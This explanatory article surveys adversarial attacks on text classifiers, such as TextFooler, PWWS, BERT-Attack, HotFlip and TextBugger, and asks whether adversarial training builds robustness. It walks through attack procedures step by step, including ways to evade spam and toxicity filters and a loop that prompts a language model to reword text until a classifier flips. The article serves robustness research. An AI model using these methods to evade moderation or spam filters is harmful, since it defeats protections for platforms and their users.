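# Adversarial training for language models: how similarity-preserving attacks on text are made, and whether training on them makes models more robust

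## What is an adversarial example for text, and what is adversarial training?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine learning model labels it differently, although a person would still give it the original label. For text, the input might be a film review labelled "positive" or an email labelled "spam". *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library of that name for attacking language models, gives an example using a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Perfect" is changed to "Spotless", it labels the sentence negative with 100% confidence, although the meaning is the same. Researchers call the change to the original text a perturbation, the procedure that searches for it an attack,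 and the model under attack the victim model.

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples from the training data, gives each one the label of its original text, and trains the model on them, usually together with the originals. This is meant to stop the model from failing on altered texts, including ones it was not trained on.

Some writers use the term more broadly. The TextAttack library's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* (NLP is natural language processing) counts any input designed to fool a model as an adversarial example, even one written from scratch, and reserves "adversarial perturbation" for altered inputs. The narrower sense, limited to altered inputs, is the useful one for training because an altered text can reuse the original's known label, provided the alteration didn't change the correct label.

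The problem is practical because many language models are used where somebody gains by fooling them. Spammers have reason to reword their messages until a filter lets them through, and research on attacks against spam classifiers goes back at least to 2004. People also have reason to evade moderation tools. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) cites a demonstration that putting spaces or dots between the characters of a word could drastically change the toxicity score from Perspective, Google's moderation tool. Website owners reword pages to climb in search rankings. Reward models, which score another language model's answers while it trains, can be fooled without anyone trying to, because training pushes the model being trained towards whatever text scores well, including text that scores well by mistake.

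*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) distinguishes general robustness, which concerns accidental variation in real text, from adversarial robustness, which concerns changes chosen to cause an error. A model may handle most typos and still fail on one chosen by an attacker.

### Why text is harder to attack than images

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image classification, and Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a classifier assign it a class of their choosing. With changes too small to see, they got one network to label a series of quite different photographs "ostrich". They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on handwritten digits. The classifier got none of the adversarial versions right, but it still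 got about half the digits right under noise that was more than fifteen times as large and left them barely readable.

That search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's prediction is, and the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The method changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. In the paper's best-known picture, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), this change makes the model label a panda a "gibbon". The ε used was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

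None of this carries over directly to text, because an attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter but can't move a word a small part of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". A gradient can still help the attacker guess which swap would do the most damage, as in HotFlip, but the attacker has to search among words or characters that exist. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) counts (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions of a text of N words with M possible substitutes for each. For 20 words and 8 substitutes per word, that is about 10^19.

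A reader can notice any edit to a text. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, say that replacing many words with near neighbours, the analogue of shifting many pixels a little, produces sentences that look odd to a reader. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), a survey, Papernot generated the first adversarial examples for text in 2016. Alzantot and colleagues say this early work minimised the number of replaced words without regard to meaning or grammar, which made the results incoherent.

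The most serious difference is that a single word can reverse the meaning. As Ebrahimi and colleagues point out, changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" should change a sentiment classifier's answer. That change in answer doesn't reveal a fault in the model, because the review now means something different. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) also lists language's sensitivity to tokenization, the step that splits text into the pieces a model processes. Inserting one character can change how a word is split.

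### Same meaning or same look

Because every edit to text is visible, an attack needs a standard other than invisibility for "almost the same". TextAttack's documentation sorts attacks by two such standards.

A meaning-preserving attack changes words or sentences but is meant to keep the meaning the same, ideally producing a paraphrase. It might exchange synonyms such as "perfect" and "spotless". A look-preserving attack changes characters but is meant to keep the text looking the same to a reader. In an example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, a model classifies a report on the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township, as world news with 57% confidence. When "mood" in the phrase "mood of optimism" is misspelt as "mooP", the model classifies the report as science and technology with 95% confidence. "MooP" is not a word, so the attack relies on readers easily recognising it as "mood".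 Some attacks, such as TextBugger, use both synonyms and character edits.

An attack can also get around both standards by adding a sentence instead of rewording the text. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this because they thought automatic paraphrase was too unreliable. One of their paragraphs names John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. When they appended a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in an invented "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model switched its answer from Elway to Dean. The new sentence adds to what the paragraph says, but the correct answer is still Elway. Jia and Liang saw this as the opposite of the weakness in image models, which are oversensitive to changes that don't matter. They considered the reading systems too stable, because the systems failed to distinguish a sentence that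 answers the question from one that only shares words with it.

### What the attacker can see, and what counts as success

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the model's output, usually a label with a confidence score. White-box access saves a great deal of work. For example, HotFlip estimates the best character swap with one forward and one backward pass through the model, while an attacker without gradients would have to test the swaps one by one.

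Keeping a model's internals secret gives it only weak protection. The black-box attack by Alzantot and colleagues changed the model's classification of 97% of the film reviews they tried, while changing 14.7% of the words on average. One version of Jia and Liang's attack does not query the model. It adds a random distracting sentence that human checkers have approved, which cut one reading system's F1 score from 75.5 to 45.7. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, out of 100. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that many adversarial images made for one network also fool another, so an attacker can make examples on their own model and use them against someone else's.

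Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives the wrong label the attacker wants, such as "ostrich" in the earlier example. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a targeted attack is never easier. When there are only two labels, such as positive and negative, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong label.

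### Three measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model labels correctly. By convention, an attack skips the texts that the model already gets wrong. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the attack changes the model's correct prediction, and a lower rate means a more robust model. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the model still labels correctly after the attack.

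Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an attack flips 600 of those 900. Clean accuracy is 90%. Attack success is 600/900, or 66.7%. The model still has 300 of the 1,000 texts right, so accuracy under attack is 30%. The three figures hang together:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The choice between the last two measures can change whether a defence appears to work. If a training method lowers clean accuracy to 60% and attack success from 66.7% to 60%, the model is more robust as measured by attack success. But it now gets only 240 of the 1,000 texts right under attack, down from 300.

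Both figures also depend heavily on the attack. Morris and colleagues trained one small model to a clean accuracy of 77.3%. Its accuracy fell to 59.0% under the Pruthi attack, which makes typos; to 23.5% under DeepWordBug, which also edits characters; and to 2.2% under TextFooler, which swaps synonyms. Stricter rules about which changes are allowed lower attack success rates, as Yoo and Qi note about their own low rates, so success rates from papers with different rules are not comparable.

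### The models and datasets that recur

Most of the research uses a small stock of victim models:

- LSTM (long short-term memory): an older kind of network that processes a text word by word and carries a memory forward.
- BERT: a model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained on unlabelled text, using the context on both sides of each word. Adding one output layer and training a little further turns it into a classifier.
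- RoBERTa: a 2019 variant of BERT with a longer pretraining on more text.

The datasets are mostly reviews:

- IMDB: 50,000 labelled film reviews, half for training and half for testing, with an average length of 239 words.
- Rotten Tomatoes, also called MR: about 10,700 snippets of film reviews, around 20 words each.
- Yelp: customers' reviews of restaurants and other businesses.
- SST-2: sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative.
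- SNLI: pairs of sentences, with the task of saying whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Yoo and Qi use 550,000 pairs for training.

Short texts are harder to attack because they give the attacker fewer words to change. The attack that flipped predictions on 97% of IMDB reviews succeeded on 70% of SNLI pairs, where the second sentence has about nine words. In one pair, replacing "runner" with "racer" changed the model's prediction from entailment to contradiction.

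### Where adversarial training came from

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues added adversarial images to the training data and saw a small gain in ordinary accuracy, but each image took too long to make. The fast gradient sign method was fast enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to generate new adversarial images throughout training, using the current version of the model each time. The error rate on adversarial handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the trained model's wrong predictions still had an average confidence of 81.4%.

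Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave adversarial training its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. An attacker picks the most damaging change from an allowed set, and training minimises the damage. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. In these experiments, the attacker could change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. Much of the difficulty with text comes from the lack of a similarly simple rule for which rewordings keep its meaning.

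Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) were the first to apply adversarial training to a text model, in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They shifted the word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside the model. The shifted vectors correspond to no actual word, and an attacker presumably cannot produce them, so Miyato et al. offered the method only as a way to improve the classifier, not as a defence. A variant that also uses unlabelled reviews cut the error on IMDB from 7.39% to 5.91%.

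Training on altered text that a person could read gave mixed results from the start. Jia and Liang retrained a reading comprehension system on paragraphs with a distracting sentence at the end, and its F1 score under that attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the sentence to the beginning and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original, apparently because it had learnt to ignore the last sentence.

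Ebrahimi and colleagues did better with character swaps generated afresh during training. Their attack's success rate fell from 98.2% to 69.3%, compared with 87.4% when they trained with noise on the embeddings, and errors on clean text fell slightly. They still judged the result unacceptable, and blamed the weaker, faster attack that they had to use in training. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews to the IMDB training set. The new model labelled those reviews almost perfectly but was no more robust to fresh attacks than before. This was only a small amount of adversarial training, though, since the 1,000 reviews were a fixed batch alongside 25,000 ordinary ones.

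In 2021, Yoo and Qi complained that most studies tested adversarial training only against the attack used in the training, where an improvement is "hardly surprising". *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) still calls adversarial training a popular countermeasure and describes building defences that withstand novel attacks as an unsolved problem.

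## How is a text changed so that its meaning stays the same?

Most meaning-preserving attacks replace words with near-synonyms. If each of a text's N words can either stay or be replaced by one of M substitutes, there are (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions, by Yoo and Qi's count. Even a 20-word text with only 5 substitutes per word has 6^20 − 1, or about 3.7 × 10^15. An attacker who could query the victim model a thousand times a second would need more than 100,000 years to try them all.

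Every practical attack uses a guided search to test a tiny fraction of a text's possible versions. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) splits the job into two parts: deciding which substitutes to allow for each word, and searching among their combinations. The choice of substitutes largely determines whether the altered text still means the same thing. It also limits what any search can find, because a word with no permitted substitutes can't change.

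### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that became a standard baseline for later attacks. One example in the paper is a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and an LSTM then labelled the review positive. The steps below follow this review, with illustrative confidence scores.

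1. **Rank the words.** TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Suppose the model is 95% confident that the review is negative, but only 70% confident once "contrived" is gone. The importance of "contrived" is then 0.25. If a deletion changes the label by itself, the attack also adds the rise in the new label's score, which pushes that word further up the ranking. It then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because swapping them tends to ruin the grammar.
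2. **Fetch neighbours.** For the top word, the attack looks up the 50 nearest words in a counter-fitted embedding, a set of word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. It keeps only those whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way.
3. **Filter by part of speech.** An adjective may replace only an adjective, and a noun only a noun.
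4. **Filter by sentence.** TextFooler puts each remaining candidate into the review. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, then compares the new version with the old one. The attack discards candidates whose similarity falls below a preset threshold.
5. **Query and swap.** The victim model scores every version that is left. If any of them changes the label, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the swap that lowers the model's confidence the most and moves on to the next word.

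In the example, "engineered" might lower the confidence to 78%, "fully" to 60% and "circumstances" to 45%, at which point the label changes. A word stays unchanged if no candidate both passes the filters and lowers the confidence. The attack fails if the list runs out before the label changes.

For a text of 20 words with 5 usable substitutes each, this procedure needs at most about 120 queries, 20 for the deletions and 100 for the swaps. It needs so few because it handles the words one at a time and never returns to an earlier one.

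Jin and colleagues describe the sentence filter as comparing each candidate with the original text, but their pseudocode compares it with the version altered so far. Under the pseudocode, each swap could pass the filter while the text drifted away from the original over several swaps.

These are Jin and colleagues' results for BERT:

| Dataset | Average words per text | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
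|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News (news reports in four categories) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

The LSTM did worse than BERT on IMDB, where its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3% after the attack changed about one word in twenty. On a dataset of real and fake news, the attack could easily get a real article labelled fake, but the reverse was much harder.

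Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of the attack, help explain these numbers. When TextFooler changed the same share of words but chose them at random instead of by importance, BERT's accuracy on MR fell to only 68.3%, rather than 11.5%. So most of the damage comes from finding the few words that the model relies on. Removing the sentence filter lowered accuracy further, to 6.2%, but made the substitutes worse. For example, "melrose place" became "melrose mise" instead of "melrose spot".

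The filters still let mistakes through. A counter-fitted embedding has a single vector for all of a word's senses, so the attack can choose a synonym for the wrong sense. It changed "One man shows the ransom money" to "One man testify the ransom money". The part-of-speech filter can also miss errors. Because "biking" can be a noun, the filter let the attack replace it with "motorcycle" where the sentence needed a verb.

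Other errors depend on the task. Changing "kid" to "girl" rarely affects whether a review is positive, but it can change the correct answer in an entailment task. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is. If an attack makes this swap and the model changes its answer, the attack may count as a success even though the new answer is right.

### Substitutes from dictionaries

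A thesaurus seems a safer source of synonyms than distances between vectors. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took theirs from WordNet, a large database of English that groups words by meaning. Their attack, PWWS, first finds the most damaging synonym for each word, the one that lowers the model's confidence in the correct label the most. It then measures each word's saliency, the fall in confidence when an "unknown word" marker takes the word's place. The score that sets the order of replacement combines the two:

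H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i

Here S_i is the saliency of word i, ΔP_i is the fall in the model's confidence when its best synonym replaces it, and softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. The attack makes the swaps in descending order of H until the model's predicted label changes.

TextFooler ranks words only by the effect of deleting them, so it can start by replacing an important word whose synonyms have little effect on the model's output. PWWS also considers how much the available synonym changes the output. On IMDB, it cut the accuracy of a convolutional network, which classifies text by short runs of neighbouring words, from 86.6% to 5.5% while replacing 3.8% of the words. Ranking by saliency alone left the accuracy at 9.6% and replaced 14.4% of the words.

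Most of that improvement probably comes from ΔP. Saliencies lie between −1 and 1, so the softmax can weight one word at most about seven times as heavily as another, and in a long review the weights will usually be close to equal.

WordNet's synonyms can have the wrong connotation. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a fan writes that a film was "funny as hell", and PWWS changes "funny" to "laughable", which is usually an insult.

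PWWS also has a rule for named entities such as people, places and organisations. It replaces an entity with a common one of the same type from texts with other labels. This probably explains an example in which a reviewer's rating of a film changes from "1/10" to "7". That single change switched the model's prediction from negative to positive. The rest of the review still tells people not to watch the film, so a reader would probably still label it negative, but the sentence about the rating no longer means the same thing.

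A thesaurus also leaves many words without substitutes. Zang and colleagues found that WordNet had only about three per word on average, and none for "pie". They used HowNet instead, a database that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. Their attack lets one word replace another if both have the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. This gave 11 to 14 substitutes per word. For a 20-word text, raising the number of substitutes per word from 3 to 13 increases the number of possible versions from about 10^12 to about 10^23.

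HowNet offers more substitutes because it uses a looser idea of sameness. Its substitutes for "pie" included cake and pizza, but also ham, popcorn and 55 more. Its two thousand units of meaning, called sememes, are too few to tell every food apart, so words with matching sememes may share little more than a category. Swapping one food for another may be harmless in a film review, where "pie" seldom affects the verdict, but it would often change the answer in an entailment task.

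Embeddings did no better on "pie". Their list contained "tart" and "cheesecake", but also "shoemaker", presumably because "cobbler" can mean either a dessert or a person who mends shoes.

### Substitutes from masked language models

Dictionaries and word vectors give the same substitutes for a word wherever it appears. In "The restaurant service was poor", a substitute for "poor" could be "broke", which fits a person without money but not a restaurant's service. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses this example to argue for using masked language models to choose substitutes, because these models learn to fill in hidden words from their context.

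The BAE attack ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the model's prediction, as TextFooler does. It masks the top-ranked word and takes BERT's 50 most likely words for the gap. When replacing a word, it discards candidates with a different part of speech from the original. It also requires the altered text to have a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder. BAE can also insert a new word beside the original, or replace a word and then insert another next to it.

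The guesses usually fit the grammar, but they may not mean the same thing as the missing word. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that if BAE hides "good" in "the food was good", BERT may suggest "bad". Both words fit the sentence equally well, so the attack depends on the sentence encoder to reject changes that reverse the meaning. The encoder is a weak safeguard, since replacing and inserting words together produced higher similarity scores than replacing alone, yet human readers agreed less often with the original label.

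BAE's strength comes largely from inserting words. On Yelp, BERT's accuracy fell to 27% under TextFooler, 31% when BAE only replaced words, and 12% when BAE could also insert them. Against an LSTM, replacement alone was more effective than TextFooler, lowering accuracy to 20% rather than 28%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that a BERT classifier is more robust to words proposed by BERT because the two models started from the same parameters.

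*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps the original word visible while BERT predicts replacements for it, so the suggestions stay closer to that word. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as plausible. The attack is also fast because it gets suggestions for every position from a single pass through BERT. It took 16 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42 for TextFooler. On IMDB, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, using 454 queries per review, fewer than half as many as TextFooler.

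BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. Li and colleagues concede that antonyms and unrelated words still get through. One of their examples changes "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", which is a stronger claim. In another, "I highly recommend it" becomes "I inordinately recommend it", which keeps the praise but sounds odd.

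CLARE, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, allows three kinds of edit at every position. It can replace a word, insert one after it, or merge two neighbouring words into one, as when "New York" becomes "York". For each edit, CLARE makes a gap and collects the words z that pass two tests:

- the masked language model, a small version of RoBERTa, gives z a probability above a threshold k;
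- the sentence encoder gives the altered text a similarity to the original above a threshold ℓ.

CLARE picks the candidate word that leaves the victim model least confident in the correct label. It finds the best edit for every position before making any, then applies the edits one by one, strongest first. CLARE and PWWS both use the damage that each available edit would do in their rankings, whereas BAE and BERT-Attack choose a position before generating candidate words for it.

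Against BERT on AG News, CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of texts while changing 6.1% of the words. BERT-Attack succeeded on 63.4% while changing 7.9%, and TextFooler on 56.1% while changing 23.3%. TextFooler's own paper implies a success rate of about 87% on this dataset, so the experimental setup clearly affects the success rate.

In the same experiment, a second language model filtered out any of TextFooler's substitutes that did not fit the context. TextFooler's success rate then fell from 56.1% to 23.1%, so more than half of its successes had depended on such substitutes.

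A fluent edit can still change the meaning. Inserting "highly" into "I recommend" reads naturally but adds something the writer did not say, and a merge deletes something. CLARE checks meaning only with a sentence encoder, the same kind of check that TextFooler and BAE use.

### Searching the combinations

TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE all use greedy search, making the change that looks best at each step and never undoing it. This takes little compute, but the best first change may not belong to the best combination.

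Other attacks work with many altered versions of the text at once. The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which is modelled on natural selection, starts with 60 versions, each with one word changed. To make a change, the attack picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours. It looks up the 8 nearest words in a counter-fitted embedding, keeps the 4 that a language model rates as fitting the context best, and inserts the one that most raises the attacked model's score for the label the attacker wants.

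The attack then ranks the 60 versions by that score. If the best one gets the desired label, the search ends. Otherwise, that version passes unchanged into the next generation, and the attack makes the others by combining pairs of parents. Higher-scoring versions are more likely to become parents. Each word in a child comes at random from one of its two parents, and the attack then changes one more word. The attack fails if it doesn't get the desired label within 20 generations, or if it has to change more than 20% of the words in a review or 25% in an SNLI sentence.

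Combining parents made the attack much more effective. Greedily repeating the single-word change, without a population, succeeded on 52% of IMDB reviews and changed 19% of the words. The full genetic attack succeeded on 97% and changed fewer words.

The genetic attack is slow. Alzantot and colleagues reported 43.5 seconds for each successful attack on an LSTM, using reviews of at most 100 words. In the BERT-Attack experiments, which used longer reviews and targeted BERT, the genetic attack took 2,582 seconds per review.

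Particle swarm optimisation, which Zang and colleagues combined with HowNet, also keeps a population, but its members move towards good solutions instead of breeding. Each "particle" is one version of the text. It has a record of the best version it has been so far, and the whole swarm shares a record of the best version any particle has found. In each round, a particle may copy words from its own best version, then from the swarm's best. For every word position d, a number called the velocity sets the probability of copying:

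v_d ← ω·v_d + (1 − ω)·[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)]

Here x_d is the particle's current word, p_d is the word in its own best version, and g_d is the word in the swarm's best. The function I compares two words, and the sigmoid turns v_d into a probability. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search, so earlier velocities count less over time.

Zang and colleagues define I as +1 when the words match and −1 when they differ. This definition makes copying less likely when the words differ, which is the only case where copying changes anything, so the paper may have the signs reversed.

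Early in the search, a particle is more likely to move towards the best version it has found itself, which keeps the swarm spread out. Later, it is more likely to move towards the best version found by the whole swarm. Random single-word changes add variety. They become rarer as a version moves away from the original, and stop once half of its words differ. The attack discards any result with more than 25% of the words changed.

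With 60 particles and at most 20 rounds, the attack succeeded against BERT on 98.7% of IMDB reviews, 91.2% of SST-2 sentences and 78.9% of SNLI pairs. Part of this success came from the search method, since a greedy search using the same HowNet substitutes succeeded on 74.8% of the SST-2 sentences.

Researchers still use genetic search. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents GAversary, which picks words at random to avoid getting stuck and finds similar words using GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. The paper reports larger drops in accuracy than other leading attacks cause. However, GloVe vectors on their own reflect the contexts in which words appear, and antonyms such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts. A larger drop is evidence of a better attack only if the original labels are still correct for the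 altered texts.

### Estimating a swap from the gradient

All the attacks so far learn what a swap does by trying it. HotFlip, the white-box attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, estimates the effect of every possible swap at once. It does this by treating each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per character of the alphabet, where the character present has a 1 and all the others have a 0. Changing character a to character b at position i means lowering one entry from 1 to 0 and raising another from 0 to 1. If J is the model's loss, the estimated rise in loss is:

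∂J/∂x_i^(b) − ∂J/∂x_i^(a)

The first term estimates how much adding b increases the model's loss, and the second removes the contribution of a. One forward and one backward pass produce all these derivatives, and the attack uses the position and character with the largest difference.

This is a first-order estimate, which assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate throughout the swap. But a gradient only describes very small changes, and replacing a character is a full jump from 0 to 1, so the chosen swap can do less damage than estimated.

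HotFlip uses beam search to combine several swaps. At each step, it keeps the best few versions of the text and extends each of them, whereas a greedy search keeps only one. HotFlip adds up the estimated gains from the swaps in each version and recalculates the gradient after every swap.

With a beam of b versions and r swaps, the attack needs roughly b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Trying each change directly would take about b × r × L × V queries for a text of L characters and an alphabet of V characters. For example, with a beam of 10, three swaps, a text of 100 characters and an alphabet of 70, the attack needs about 30 passes of each kind, while trying each change directly would take about 210,000 queries.

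The same formula works for whole words if the one-hot vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary. But the swap that raises the loss most could easily be from "good" to "bad", so a word-level version needs limits on meaning. *OutFlip* (2021), which adapts HotFlip to create out-of-domain training examples, includes these limits in the formula by allowing a swap only if the two words are similar enough and have the same part of speech.

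Ebrahimi and colleagues set even stricter rules. The original word and its replacement had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they did not allow swaps of stop words or swaps between forms of the same word. With one or two swaps per sentence, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the film-review sentences that the model had labelled correctly. In one, the model's label for a negative review changed when "a good name for a movie" became "a terrific name for a movie".

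They concluded that such examples pose less of a threat to word-level models. TextFooler's results suggest that the small number of examples was due more to the strict rules than to the model's robustness. TextFooler accepts a similarity of 0.7 and can change as many words as it needs, and it reduced accuracy on similar reviews to nearly zero.

Gradients can also replace the slow ranking step in attacks that otherwise work like TextFooler. Yoo and Qi did this in A2T, an attack fast enough to use during training.

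### Rewriting the whole sentence

Synonym swaps, however many are made, leave the structure of a sentence almost unchanged. A paraphrase can change the structure, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one or moving the end of the sentence to the beginning.

An attacker can paraphrase a sentence automatically by back-translation, in which a program translates it into another language and back, often changing the wording. The attacker makes several versions, submits them to the victim model and keeps those that change its label. Jin and colleagues describe how Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) refined this method by using back-translation to derive general rewriting rules. An attacker can apply a rule to many texts instead of starting a new search for each one. In a human evaluation, the examples these rules produced were better than ones people had written.

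The method in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses a generative model to turn a text into a vector, then finds nearby vectors and turns those back into text, in the hope of producing natural sentences with similar meanings. The paper applies the method to textual entailment and machine translation, and it also works on images. Jin and colleagues say that later researchers found such generative models hard to use on text and noticed that the meaning tended to shift.

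Whole-sentence methods give the attacker less control. An attacker who swaps synonyms knows which words changed and can limit their number, whereas a paraphrase may change the whole sentence at once. Zang and colleagues note that sentences made this way usually look very different from the original and are not guaranteed to keep its label. Steering a paraphrase towards an error is also harder, because the attacker can't easily tell which part of the new wording lowered the model's confidence.

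Large language models make such changes much easier to produce, because the attacker doesn't need a synonym list, embedding or grammar filter. The attacker can give a language model a review and its label, ask for a rewording that keeps the opinion, and submit the result to the victim model. If the victim's predicted label doesn't change, the attacker gives the language model the victim's confidence score and asks for another attempt. The rewordings can combine synonym swaps with changes to the whole sentence.

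The language model has to keep the opinion while making the classifier misclassify it, but these goals conflict because the easiest way to make a positive review look less positive is to tone down the praise. BAE did this on a small scale when it changed "Our server was great" to "Our server was decent". A rewrite that softens every sentence a little may still pass a similarity filter, because it describes the same restaurant with the same complaints and compliments. A high success rate for a rewriting attack could therefore mean that the classifier is fragile, or that it detected a real change in meaning.

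## How is a text changed so that it looks the same?

Look-preserving attacks misspell words or replace letters with similar-looking ones. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, give the example of a film review that reads "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". A classifier labels it positive, but switches to negative when "beautiful" becomes "beuatiful".

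The damage starts in the tokenizer, which looks up words or pieces of words in a fixed vocabulary. This is roughly what three kinds of model receive:

| Kind of model | Tokens for "beautiful" | Tokens for "beuatiful" |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | beautiful | a marker for "unknown word" |
| Word-piece, such as BERT | beautiful | be + ua + ti + ful |
| Character-level | b, e, a, u, t, i, f, u, l | b, e, u, a, t, i, f, u, l |

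The word-piece split is an illustration, since the actual pieces depend on the model's vocabulary. A word-level model cannot tell which word it was given, because it gives every unlisted word the same vector. A word-piece model keeps all the letters, but in pieces that rarely or never appeared together in its training data.

A typo almost always produces a word that isn't in the model's vocabulary. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that there are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, while a vocabulary often has no more than 50,000 words.

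### Typos within a limit

Gao and colleagues introduced DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that inserts, deletes or substitutes a letter, or swaps two neighbouring letters. It limits the total change by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Swapping the third and fourth letters of "heart" gives "herat", which is a distance of 2 because both letters have to be substituted. A swap therefore uses up twice as much of the limit as any other edit.

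DeepWordBug first ranks the words. One of its scores is the same as the saliency in PWWS, which uses the "unknown" marker. Another, the temporal tail score, suits models that read in order. It compares the model's confidence on the end of the text with and without the word:

score(x_i) = F(x_i, x_{i+1}, …, x_n) − F(x_{i+1}, …, x_n)

F is the model's confidence in its original label. The attack then misspells the words in order of importance until it reaches the limit.

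With a limit of 30, DeepWordBug reduced accuracy across eight datasets by an average of 68% of its original value for a word-level LSTM and 48% for a character-level network. On AG News, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3%, while typos in randomly chosen words lowered it only to 89.3%.

A limit of 30 is generous for short texts. When each substitution alters a different word, the attack can misspell 30 words, and the AG News texts average only 41. Gao and colleagues justify the limit by people's ability to read sentences with a few typos, but that doesn't show that people can read a text with typos in about three quarters of its words. The emails in their spam dataset average 190 words, so the attack changed about 16% of the words in those.

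*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) did similar damage with far fewer edits. It can insert a space in a word, delete a letter, swap two letters, replace a letter with a similar-looking character or an adjacent one on the keyboard, or replace the whole word with a word close to it in an embedding space. For each word, it tries all five edits and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence the most. The black-box version first scores each sentence separately, so that it can start with those that contribute most to the label.

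In one example, TextBugger changed "awful" to "aw ful" and "cliches" to "clichs", among other edits, and a classifier that had been 99.8% confident that the review was negative became 81.0% confident that it was positive. Li and colleagues also attacked commercial sentiment services as they stood in 2018. These are the attack success rates on IMDB reviews:

| Service | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Words changed by TextBugger | TextBugger after a spelling check |
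|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
| IBM Watson | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
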